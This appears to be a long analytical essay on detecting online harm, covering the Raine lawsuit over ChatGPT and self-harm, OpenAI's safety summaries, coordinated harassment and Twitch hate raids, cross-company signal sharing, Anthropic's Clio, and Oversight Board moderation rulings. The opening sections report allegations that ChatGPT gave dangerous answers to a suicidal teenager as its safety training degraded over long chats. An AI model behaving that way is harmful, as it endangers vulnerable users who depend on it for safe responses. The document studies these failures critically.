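According to lawsuit figures reported by Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. His parents allege that 181 of these messages scored above 50% for self-harm and 23 scored above 90%. They also say that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet no safeguard ended a conversation, alerted them or insisted on human help. A photograph he uploaded on his last night, showing his preparations,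 allegedly scored 0% for self-harm.

If the figures are right, classifiers had detected a great deal, and the failure came afterwards. A method as simple as the running score is enough to detect a rise from three flags a week to 20. Applied to weekly counts with an allowance of three, the score would have grown by at least 17 in every week with 20 or more flags. The photograph is an example of the opposite problem, where scoring a single item fails completely but the history around it leaves little doubt.

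The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that in February 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations." It alleges that Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing doesn't prove that the rule change caused the increase, since his condition may have been getting worse anyway.

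Correcting for message volume, as Sentinel does, is sensible but can hide a growing risk. If Adam's use and his self-harm messages both grew roughly tenfold, the share of his messages about self-harm hardly changed, and a monitor that made this correction might have detected no increase in risk. For someone in distress, the growth in volume may itself be a warning sign, particularly when much of it comes in the middle of the night.

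OpenAI disputed the parents' account of why Adam died in a November 2025 court filing. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called his death a tragedy but said his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it.

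Both sides' figures could be correct, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer to the next message. Whether the chatbot caused his death is a separate question from whether OpenAI should have responded differently as the flags accumulated. The hundred referrals could count against OpenAI on the second question, because a monitor has reason to try something else when a response has already failed many times.

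The pattern may look more distinctive in hindsight than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users had 377 flagged messages over several months. Some would be in similar danger, while others might be novelists, trainee counsellors, or people with long-standing suicidal thoughts who find relief in writing about them. Lawsuits may reveal more. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing OpenAI, announced three more cases against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

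In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the month the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness that fits part of the allegations, although it didn't name the Raine case. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimate how serious it is.

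As a chat with an assistant gets longer, harm may become harder for the monitor to detect while the assistant becomes more likely to contribute to it. Social networks don't really have the second problem, because a long thread makes harm harder to detect but doesn't change the platform's rules. An AI company therefore has a reason to be more cautious in longer chats, regardless of the user's intentions.

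By October 2025 OpenAI was reporting better results, estimating in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. It had also begun to send the sensitive parts of conversations to models that reason before they answer, as described in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). These improvements still did not address the case of a user who talks about suicide in one chat and opens a new one the next day.

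### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI addressed this gap in May 2026 with safety summaries, which are short factual notes about things a user said earlier that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A model OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. If a later chat raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use them to calm the conversation, leave out dangerous details or suggest where to get help.

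If the man who raged about his former partner had waited a day and asked about somebody's work shift in a new chat, a monitor that read the whole new chat still could not have connected the question to his earlier messages. A one-line note from the day before would have been enough to make that connection.

OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, although it may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The company keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern, and says they are not a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

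These limits protect privacy, but they also restrict what the notes can detect. The announcement gives no retention period. The decline alleged in the Raine case took more than four months, so if OpenAI kept notes for, say, 30 days, none from December would have remained by April. Notes that record facts may also fail to show whether a user is getting better or worse. "The user has mentioned suicide" would be true in either case. *Toxicity Ahead* forecast hostility on GitHub using summaries of how a discussion was developing and how the participants were treating each other. A similar note about a user would show the direction of change, but it would involve more interpretation and so could more easily be wrong about the user's state of mind.

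OpenAI tested its changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long chat | 50% better | 16% better |
| Across several chats, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% better | 52% better |

The company credits these gains to its updates as a whole, which also included new policies and further training in using context. Since it describes the summaries as a way to carry information between chats, they may have contributed little or nothing to the improvement within a single long chat. The results of the tests across chats don't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the training.

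The percentages also lack a starting point. A 50% improvement could mean that ChatGPT went from responding safely in 40% of the long self-harm conversations to 60%, or from 64% to 96%. Still, a rate that grew by half can't have started above 67%, and if OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it can't have started above 50%. Either way, the earlier version failed at least a third of these tests. The tests were deliberately hard, so this isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, but it does show how much room for improvement remained after the 95% reported in October, which came from a different set of conversations.

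OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the notes had a trivial flaw and scored 4 while the rest were perfect. On a scale that starts at 1, it could also mean that one in six was completely wrong and the rest were perfect. The difference matters to the user because a mistaken note carries over into later conversations. For example, a novelist whose villain threatens a neighbour could find the assistant guarded the next day for no visible reason.

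The largest omission is false alarms. OpenAI did check whether the safety summaries spoiled everyday chats, and found that people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is a weak test of whether the summaries make replies too cautious. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If mistaken summaries affected a similar share of chats, more than 99.8% of the comparisons would involve no mistake, and the average would look fine. A better test would take only the chats in which a summary changed the reply and have people judge how often the change was justified. In a footnote to its October figures, OpenAI said that finding enough of these rare cases means tolerating some false positives. It has not published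 how many the safety summaries produce.

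## Detecting coordinated harassment and linking accounts

A score for each user can reveal harm that one person builds up over time, but it fails when forty people send one message each. Suppose a woman who normally gets about two replies an hour posts that somebody rang her doorbell at three in the morning. Forty accounts then ask her, in slightly different words, whether she slept well, and all their replies arrive within ten minutes.

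Her sister may have asked the same thing, so a rule against the question would be absurd. Adding up the scores by recipient instead of by sender doesn't help either. If a classifier scored each reply at 0.05 and the allowance subtracted from each score was 0.2, the running total would still be zero after forty replies.

The number of replies is more informative. At two an hour, she would expect a third of a reply in ten minutes, so forty is 120 times the usual rate. If replies arrived independently, even five in the same ten minutes would happen only slightly more than once a year. Real replies come in bursts, though, and forty people might write at once if she announced her engagement. The count shows that something unusual has happened, but a monitor still has to work out whether the senders are acting together and what they want.

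### Linking accounts that behave alike

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method for finding accounts that probably work together and applies it to five influence campaigns on Twitter. Most later work follows the same steps.

The analyst first picks a shared behaviour to look for. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a toolkit for finding accounts that retweet the same post, publish identical or similar text, share the same link or reply to the same tweet. For the forty replies, the obvious choice is writing to the same person.

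Next, a program links each pair of accounts that shared the behaviour within a set time. Without a time limit, it would also link the attackers to a friend who replied last month. With a ten-minute limit, the forty attacking accounts form 780 linked pairs, and a friend who happened to write in the same ten minutes would still be linked to all forty accounts.

A link means little if half the platform behaves the same way, so the program gives rare behaviours more weight. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 accounts have replied to the president, 50 to the woman and 50 to a local footballer. A common method takes the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that replied to that person. The president then gets a weight of 0.69 and the other two get 5.30 each. The program compares two accounts, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

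similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the weight of person i if account a replied to them, and zero otherwise. Suppose one account replied to the president and the woman, and another replied to the president and the footballer. Their similarity is 0.5 if everyone counts equally but only 0.02 with the weights, because all they have in common is replying to the president, which half the platform did.

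The method works poorly on a single attack because any two accounts that have replied only to the woman get the maximum similarity of 1, whether they belong to attackers or friends. The evidence is much stronger if the accounts also reply to the same second and third targets.

Finally, the analyst removes weak links and looks for groups that remain connected. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combined five behaviours, including shared hashtags, links and images. After the researchers dropped groups of fewer than six accounts, 11 clusters remained. Together they contained 542 accounts, 1.1% of the users who had any measured similarity. Dropping small groups removes many chance matches, but it would also hide a group of five people who harass a former classmate.

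Deciding what counts as a weak link is partly a matter of judgement. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), which studied the run-up to that year's American election, used percentile cut-offs chosen to leave dense clusters, in which nearly every account was linked to every other. This assumes that coordinated accounts form dense clusters. Some pairs will also always rank in the top few percent, even on a day when nobody coordinated. The researchers also checked their method on known accounts from 26 influence campaigns and a control group of ordinary users. That is the right kind of test, but a campaign that runs for months leaves far more shared behaviour than a mob that forms for one evening.

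An analyst can also link messages instead of accounts, then look up the accounts that posted them. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey, treats the two approaches as interchangeable ways of viewing the same activity. Starting from the messages is convenient when attackers use each account only once.

### Fans, protests and breaking news

Ordinary crowds produce the same patterns. When a singer releases an album, thousands of fans may post the same hashtag and picture within minutes, and many of them did the same for the last album. When a big story breaks, strangers share the same article without contacting each other.

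Protests are harder still, because the coordination is real. A tenants' group might give its members a text to send to a city councillor, and two hundred of them post it during one lunch break. The accounts share a target, a text and a time, and they may have worked together before. A moderator can't distinguish this from an attack by looking at the network alone. The posts are acceptable because the councillor holds public office and the message is about housing, and a moderator has to know both facts.

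Twitch, a live video platform, encourages friendly viewers to act together. Streamers can send all their viewers to another channel at once, which Twitch calls a raid, and an experimental feature let a streamer suggest a message for viewers to repeat. A detector that looked only for sudden arrivals and identical text would flag both of these friendly activities.

Other evidence can help separate the cases. Fans usually follow the recipient already, while attackers often have no earlier connection with her. A large number of new accounts is suspicious, although a protest also draws people who have never posted before. The recipient's own view is often the most useful evidence. The woman with the doorbell, for example, knows whether forty strangers asking about her sleep are frightening her.

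### The 2021 hate raids on Twitch

In the summer of 2021, attackers began flooding Twitch streamers' chats with hateful messages, mostly from automated accounts. Han, Seering and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Raids on Twitch*, collected 244.7 million messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks that September and found 60 of these hate raids, on 57 channels.

The researchers started with a list of 1.3 million suspected bots that Twitch users had compiled, and found messages from 516 of these accounts in their data. They then searched for text at least 95% the same as those messages, which allowed for the random characters attackers added to avoid exact matching. They repeated the search until it turned up no new accounts, ending with 1,583. They then grouped messages that came within two minutes of each other into raids.

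Half of the raids used at least 32 bots, and one used 222. Most lasted less than 16 seconds. Nearly all the account names were random strings, and attackers had created a quarter of the accounts within two days of first using them. The messages were openly racist or antisemitic, so a reviewer would have removed almost any of them. But no reviewer can open a case in 16 seconds, and the audience and the target see everything live.

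Anti-Black racism appeared in 59 of the 60 raids, but only about a tenth of the raided streamers were Black. Han and colleagues conclude that many attackers sent the same prepared hateful messages whichever channel they picked. Attackers may have used Twitch's search labels to choose some of the channels. A label for Black or African American streamers appeared on 9.6% of the raided streams, compared with 0.2% of the others, and LGBTQ+ labels were also overrepresented.

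In interviews, seven Black or LGBTQ+ streamers described worse attacks. One was raided for about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream. Another blocked 300,000 to 400,000 bots at a time, and had to involve the police after attackers threatened violence against the streamer's children. The chat data contained no raids that long, probably in part because the researchers excluded channels with fewer than 100 viewers for privacy reasons. Their search also started from bots that volunteers had already noticed, so it would miss a different style of attack.

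Volunteers built the first defences within days, including a "panic button" that cleared the chat and limited it to subscribers. Another, a program called Sery_Bot, compared senders with shared blocklists and later checked the age of their accounts. Streamers added it to more than 55,000 channels in two months. Some users joined the attackers' groups on the chat service Discord to report them, until the attackers began vetting newcomers.

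Twitch disabled the bots quickly but was slow to stop new ones. It added phone verification towards the end of the wave and released its own version of the panic button, Shield Mode, in November 2022. All seven streamers were disappointed with its response. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary precautions, such as limits on creating accounts and a delay before new accounts can chat, might have prevented many of the attacks. That seems right for the bots, but these precautions would have done little in March 2022, when people from a far-right streaming site raided Twitch by hand.

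Attackers can use moderation against their targets. Another study with the same main title, *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), reports that some groups lured streamers into breaking Twitch's rules, collected evidence and reported the streamers to get them banned. A platform that counts forty reports as forty independent complaints can therefore help the attackers.

### Predicting raids on YouTube

Twitch's defenders reacted to raids that had already begun. In *You Know What to Do*, Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018) tried to predict at upload which YouTube videos would be raided. The title comes from a phrase that users of the forum 4chan might add when posting a link to a video they want others to attack.

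The team identified past raids using a method from an earlier study. The method measured how many hateful comments a video got per second, and how closely the timing of all its comments matched that of posts in the 4chan thread that linked to it. A video counted as raided if it got more than one hateful comment per 10,000 seconds (about nine a day) and its comments were less than a day out of sync with the thread. When the timing matched more closely, the same YouTube accounts also commented on more of the videos, which supports the idea that they were regular raiders.

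This gave 428 raided videos. For comparison, the team used 789 videos that 4chan users had linked to but not raided, and 14,444 other YouTube videos. They trained separate classifiers on each video's title and other details, its thumbnail, and its audio transcript, then combined the results.

The best result was an AUC of 94%, meaning the system scored a random raided video higher than a random unraided one 94% of the time. This overstates how well it would work in use, because most of the unraided videos had never appeared on 4chan and differed in topic. Their most common words included "music" and "love", while videos linked on 4chan were often about politics or race, so a classifier could separate many of them by topic alone. It is harder to tell raided videos from the others that 4chan users had linked to, because those two groups had more topics in common.

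Raids are also rare. If one upload in 10,000 gets raided, a system that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would find 80 raids in a million uploads and wrongly flag almost 100,000 other videos. A platform could reasonably use such predictions to offer uploaders extra control over their comments. Hiding the flagged videos would help raiders suppress the speech they target, since words such as "police" and "lives", probably from discussion of Black Lives Matter, appeared only in the raided videos.

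### Why Meta's rules need evidence beyond the content

Anyone can see a sudden rush of hateful comments under a video, but Mariconti and colleagues point out that the comments don't show that somebody organised it. In the YouTube case, the proof of organisation was on 4chan.

Since October 2021, Meta has removed mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as government dissidents and victims of violent tragedies, even if no single message breaks a rule. For other people, the policy covers objectionable content that a group directs at their inbox or personal profile. By the end of 2021, Meta also had rules against brigading, where people work together to post or comment in bulk to harass or silence someone, and mass reporting, where they work together to report someone's posts or account to get them removed.

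Meta says it needs additional information or context to enforce its mass harassment rule. For the forty replies, that could be a post in a private group telling members what to write, signs that the same accounts had targeted somebody else together, or the woman's own explanation of why the question frightens her. A reviewer who receives one reply from a queue has none of this context. The requirement also protects the tenants, because if Meta removed posts based on numbers alone, any unpopular official could have a petition removed.

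The drawback is that investigators, who are best placed to collect the evidence, have time for only a few cases. A woman who is neither a dissident nor well known may not get their attention before the forty accounts have moved on.

### What companies share through Lantern

When the evidence is on another company's service, that company has to share it. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual abuse, has run a programme for this, called Lantern, since 2023. Lantern's members share web addresses, digital fingerprints of abuse images, keywords and account details, which the programme calls signals. Lantern doesn't cover the harassment of adults, but it shows how companies might link accounts across services.

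According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, members shared 983,602 signals that year, of which only 6,941 were account details. In one case, Meta found a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual images. Meta shared his Discord account names and other details, which Roblox used to find other accounts belonging to a user it had already banned. This is ban evasion (returning under a new account after removal), and Roblox might not have recognised the user without outside help.

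The programme counts only the actions that companies take in addition to what the company that shared the signal had already done. The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| Result of shared signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

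Action against accounts fell by more than two thirds, although the number of actively contributing companies rose from 12 to 23. The Tech Coalition says the figures are minimums, because reporting is voluntary, and that they change as companies alter how they count. The figures therefore can't show whether Lantern became less effective. They also don't show how often a signal pointed to an innocent person.

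A central privacy objection is that if one company wrongly links somebody to child abuse and shares the account, the suspicion can follow that person to services where they have done nothing wrong, and they may never learn why. Lantern requires a person to check each signal before it is shared, and each recipient must find a violation of its own rules before acting. BSR, a consultancy that the Tech Coalition hired to assess the human rights risks, warned that legal pressure could still lead companies to act on every signal automatically, and that governments could coerce members into handing over information about users. Members must refuse contributions from governments and disclose any government request within 14 days. BSR also recommended quality checks and an advisory board, and suggested looking into outside audits.

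AI companies have only begun to take part. Social media companies supplied all 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, most commonly links to apps that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. OpenAI joined Lantern in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). AI companies already cooperate to protect their own business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information about attempts to copy their models. So the obstacles to a similar exchange about harassment are probably more legal and ethical than technical.

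### Groups of accounts that use an assistant

An AI company sees a different part of a campaign than a platform does. The accounts that post the messages have no reason to send them to an assistant, but the organiser might ask it for forty friendly ways to ask a woman whether she slept well. That request is more revealing than any of the resulting replies. The varied wording also makes the campaign harder for the platform to detect, since Han and colleagues found raids by searching for nearly identical text.

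The organiser can make the request less obvious by spreading it over several chats, accounts or companies. This is the real counterpart of coordination on social media, because in both cases one person or group is behind activity that looks unconnected.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. The people behind one cluster used ChatGPT to write comments claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The comments were a violation because they were part of a covert campaign, but a monitor would have no reason to stop any single one, since many Americans sincerely believe the same thing.

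In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation that included mass commenting and a Russian one that ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a blog's account of the report, says that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. OpenAI could therefore read about the organisation, which a social media platform has to guess at from the posts, but it saw few of the posts themselves.

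Anthropic described a similar division of labour in 2025, when it banned a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas. Claude wrote some of the comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share.

These reports show that AI companies can link accounts and identify campaigns even when most of the individual requests look ordinary. They don't show how reliably companies can do this, because a company can report only the operations it finds, and none of these reports gives the share of banned accounts that turned out to be innocent. The operations were also large and organised. Five teenagers using free accounts to torment a classmate would leave much less evidence and would be unlikely to interest a team that tracks foreign governments.

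Companies can link some accounts without reading the conversations, by comparing payment details, devices and when the accounts are active. They can look for users who come back after a ban in the same way. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that some people banned for illegal activity open new accounts and that its investigators watch for this. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had also blocked new registrations when it banned a scam network in Cambodia. Such measures don't always work. The person behind the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI had banned the first.

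Comparing what users write also produces false clusters. Thirty pupils may paste the same essay question on the same evening, and thousands of people may try a viral prompt. Family members and library users share devices, so even a technical link doesn't prove that one person is behind two accounts.

### What Clio can group, and what it leaves out

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns across conversations without staff reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main steps. A language model writes a short description of what the user wanted from each chat, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The system discards groups with too few users or chats (for example, fewer than 50 chats). Another model then grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

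When Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024, it described a case similar to the forty replies. Anthropic had used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam meant to rank highly in search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network.

Harassment of one person would be much harder to find this way, because the steps that protect users also remove the evidence. If the description leaves out the woman's name, a request for a message asking whether she slept well would be grouped with thousands of harmless requests for friendly messages. Thirty such requests from ten people could also fall below the minimum group size. A safety team could lower the minimum and keep the names, but that would create a system for finding every user who discusses a particular person. Journalists,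 jealous partners and governments would all have reasons to want access to it.

Some private information may get through despite the safeguards. Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive several steps, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a whole community without naming anyone. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an outsider might extract private information from the results.

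### The missing report from the target

The methods that worked on social media depended heavily on information from the people under attack. Han and colleagues started with a list of bots that Twitch users had compiled, and streamers could describe an attack while it was happening. An AI company can't get this information from the target, who doesn't know about the chat. The company also can't tell whether anyone sent the messages its assistant wrote. The rush of forty replies, the clearest sign of an attack, happens on a service the company can't see.

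A company could let people who don't use its assistant report messages they have received. If the woman submitted the forty replies, software could search the assistant's recent output for close matches. Finding a single chat that had produced all forty would be good evidence. A match for one short question would mean little, because the assistant may have written the same question for thousands of people. The search would fail if the attackers had reworded the text or used a model on their own computers.

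Such a service would also attract abuse. Someone who wanted to know whether a colleague had used an assistant to write an anonymous complaint could submit the complaint and claim harassment. The company would have to keep the search result to itself and act only after a person had read the matching chat. The woman might then never learn whether her report had led to anything.

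## What human reviewers see and which rules they apply

Software can score and link messages, but on most services a person decides the doubtful cases. A correct flag doesn't help if that person can't see why the message is harmful or if the company's rules don't let them act on it.

### How a report reaches a decision

Suppose a resident of Elm Street has learned what the gardeners mean by "weeding" and reports the gardeners' Facebook post, "The gardeners will be on Elm Street this Saturday." In two Oversight Board cases, *Knin cartoon* (2022) and *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta explained much of what would happen next. Both rulings concerned posts that Meta's reviewers had wrongly left up.

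The report may wait a long time because software ranks reports and this post looks harmless. A routing system should then send it to a reviewer who knows the language and the region. The reviewer sees the post with any picture, video or caption. Under Meta's guidance, they should also consider the comments and, if the reported item is a comment, the post it appears under.

According to *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a typical moderator at an outside contractor judges hundreds of items a day, each in seconds. Moderators have to memorise the policies they apply, which are complex and change often. The review tool may not show everything relevant, and a moderator who stops to investigate risks missing the employer's performance targets.

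The reviewer then compares the post with the written rules. Meta prohibits veiled threats, but reviewers need additional context to enforce that rule. A street name and a day of the week don't provide any, so the reviewer will probably leave the post up.

The resident can appeal, and another person will look at the post. An appeal is most useful if the user can explain the code. Casey Fiesler, a researcher who took part in Blackwell's workshops, had heard from TikTok creators that the platform's appeal form no longer asked for a reason.

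If more people report the post, more reviewers may see it. But once enough reviewers have judged it harmless within a certain period, Meta's software rejects further reports automatically. This spares reviewers repeated work, though it also prevents those reports from prompting another review, even when their growing number might suggest that reviewers missed something.

Since 2025 Meta has used large language models more widely to give a second opinion, mainly on content that its systems have already flagged for removal. This can prevent the removal of an innocent post, but a harmful post that everyone has judged innocent would usually not get a second opinion. A reviewer can also escalate a post to a specialist team, which has more context and may consider what the author intended. Meta encourages reviewers to do this when in doubt, but a reviewer who takes the gardeners literally would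 see no reason to escalate.

### Why companies prefer literal rules

Meta told the Board that it instructs ordinary reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, so that they avoid subjective decisions and treat similar posts alike. Blackwell's participants also valued consistency. One, a data scientist at Twitter, pointed out that slow and uneven enforcement encourages scammers, who may think three days on the platform are worth the risk of a ban.

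Literal rules are also easier to check. Two reviewers can quickly agree on whether a post names an ethnic group, and an auditor can confirm their answer, but the reviewers may never agree on whether the author despises that group. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so inconsistent decisions would give the software contradictory examples.

Some disagreement remains under any set of rules, as Willner's test with child abuse material at Facebook showed. Kristen Vaccaro, a computer scientist who took part in Blackwell's workshops, expected some disagreement no matter how toxic a post was, and much more in borderline cases.

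People write coded messages so that the literal reading is harmless. Reviewers who follow a literal rule perfectly will therefore all reach the same wrong decision. Meta audits all its review teams every week, which should show where reviewers depart from the guidance but is less likely to reveal mistakes in the guidance itself.

### A Burmese insult and a Croatian cartoon

In April 2021, two months after a military coup in Myanmar, a Facebook user there posted ideas for cutting off the army's money. The user mentioned in passing that people in Hong Kong had moved their banking to Britain because of how "ta-yote" had treated them, and put a swear word before "ta-yote". In Burmese, "ta-yote" can mean either China or Chinese people. Facebook's reviewers decided that it included the people, so they treated the phrase as ethnic abuse.

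About half a million people had viewed the post, and none had reported it. Reviewers saw it because software had picked a shared copy as a possible training example for a classifier. A reviewer labelled the copy as hate speech, Facebook deleted it, and an automated account sent the original for review. Two more reviewers agreed with the first, and a fourth rejected the user's appeal. All four were on Facebook's Burmese team.

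The Oversight Board restored the post later that year in its *Myanmar bot* ruling. The Board consulted two translators, one inside Myanmar and one outside, and neither had any doubt that the word referred to the Chinese state. The sentence containing the word was a complaint about China's financial policies in Hong Kong, and the rest of the post was about politics.

The reviewers' mistake came from an unpublished Facebook policy as well as poor Burmese. Facebook told the Board that it treated this phrase as an attack on both the people and the country unless the user made clear that they meant only the country. Facebook had some reason for caution, because anti-Chinese feeling was reportedly rising after the coup and an alleged arson attack on a Chinese-financed factory had injured or killed several Chinese people. But Burmese uses one word for a country and its people, so the policy could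 lead reviewers to treat ordinary swearing at a government as hate speech. A classifier might also have learned the same mistake from the reviewers' labels.

The Board asked Facebook to provide its internal guidance in the language its reviewers work in. It also said Facebook should publish any internal guidance that changes how its public rules apply.

Meta's reviewers made the opposite mistake with the cartoon from Croatia. In December 2021, a Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* in which rats overrun the city of Knin. A piper leads them into a tractor, they disappear, and everyone else lives happily ever after. The video never mentions Serbs. But Croatian forces retook Knin from Serb control in 1995, and some of the Serbs who fled the region left on tractors. The rats also sing a song about a Serbian wartime leader.

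Users reported the video 397 times, including 362 times for hate speech. Croatian-speaking reviewers made about 40 decisions on it, most of them on appeal. They found no violation each time, and none of them escalated the case. By then the video had more than 380,000 views.

Meta removed the video in late January 2022, after the Board had chosen the case for a full review. Meta first told the Board that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not the letter. While preparing its explanation, it decided that the video broke the letter as well. Meta had told the 397 users that the video was acceptable, and it didn't notify them when it changed its mind.

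Extra reviews help when reviewers make unrelated mistakes. For example, if three people are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. But if reviewers had independently had even a 10% chance of recognising the attack in each of the 40 decisions, the chance of missing it in all 40 would have been only about 1.5%. The reviewers therefore probably made the mistake for a shared reason. Meta said the reviewers had assumed that the policy didn't cover groups that a post identifies only implicitly.

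The Oversight Board found that the policy already covered implicit references to protected groups and told Meta to say so clearly. Under its recommendation, such a reference counts if people would reasonably understand it. This lets a reviewer consider what the audience understood without guessing what the author intended. The comments and reports showed that many viewers had understood the cartoon.

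In the Burmese case, the Board also considered the audience, and counted the lack of reports as one sign among several that the post was acceptable. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence in a private group whose members all enjoy the insult. Reports can also mislead, since people sometimes coordinate them to silence someone. Audience reactions are useful mainly because they can help a reviewer spot a harmless-looking post that deserves a closer look.

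### Two posts with monkey emojis

The 2026 ruling concerned two posts from May 2025. By then, Meta's guidance was much better suited to judging implied meaning. Meta listed the monkey emoji there as a possible attack and told reviewers to consider everything around the emoji.

One post was a Facebook video from Brazil that used a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men fight over a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and used a monkey emoji as the caption. The other was a comment on an Instagram video in which someone in Ireland condemned a racist incident. The commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with all the people he represented with monkey emojis.

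| Stage | Brazilian video | Irish comment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Judged it harmless | Couldn't confidently identify the language as English, so took no action |
| User reports | 12 people | 62 people |
| After the reports | No priority for human review | No priority for human review |
| Appeal | Reviewer left it up | Reviewer left it up |
| After the Board chose the case | Meta removed it in July 2025 | Meta removed it in July 2025 |

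Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misuse of the emoji guidance, and problems with language and tools. A routing fault also meant that the first reviewer of the Brazilian video didn't know Portuguese. Meta says it has fixed the fault.

Clearer rules evidently weren't enough. The reviewer of the Irish comment needed to look at the video above it, as the guidance instructed, but still made the wrong decision. The reason is hard to tell from outside, though reviewers with only seconds for each decision will sometimes skip the context, whatever their instructions.

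Banning the emoji would also have been a mistake. The Oversight Board looked at 150 of the most popular public posts with the monkey emoji on Facebook and another 150 on Instagram, and found that it usually accompanied videos of monkeys, memes and pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users meant it as an insult, while others used it when describing racism they had faced or, apparently, joking about themselves.

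Meta has its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. Since January 2025 the company has also generally waited for a report from a user or a trusted outside organisation before removing hateful content. Removing a post with an implied insult therefore depends heavily on somebody reporting it and on a reviewer understanding the report.

The Board made three new recommendations. Meta answered each one in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), which it last updated in April 2026.

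The Board asked Meta to audit the data that trains its hateful conduct classifiers, and to keep adding examples of emojis in all languages, including new hateful uses. Meta said it was "implementing in full". It said it already updates the data, generally every day, and that more advanced AI will help with changing slang and emoji meanings. The Board had also wanted detailed results of a first audit, but Meta promised only to consider how to share relevant insights in a future confidential update.

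The Board also wanted Meta to combine its separate measures against hateful campaigns, so that they protect people a campaign targets but doesn't name. Meta classified this as work it already does and said it would give no further updates. It conceded that its policies don't explicitly mention campaigns, but said that its rules on bullying and hateful conduct cover them. This answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because Meta acts against mass harassment only after escalation, and no reviewer had escalated the Knin cartoon after 397 reports.

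Meta fully accepted the third recommendation, which was to watch for hateful emojis before, during and after major sporting events. It described special working groups, monitoring before users report anything, and reviews after each event, and it promised to tell the Board about its work at the 2026 World Cup. This may be the most useful of the three answers, because reviewers who know that a particular player is facing racist abuse have context that an emoji alone doesn't provide.

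### What 33 moderation professionals said

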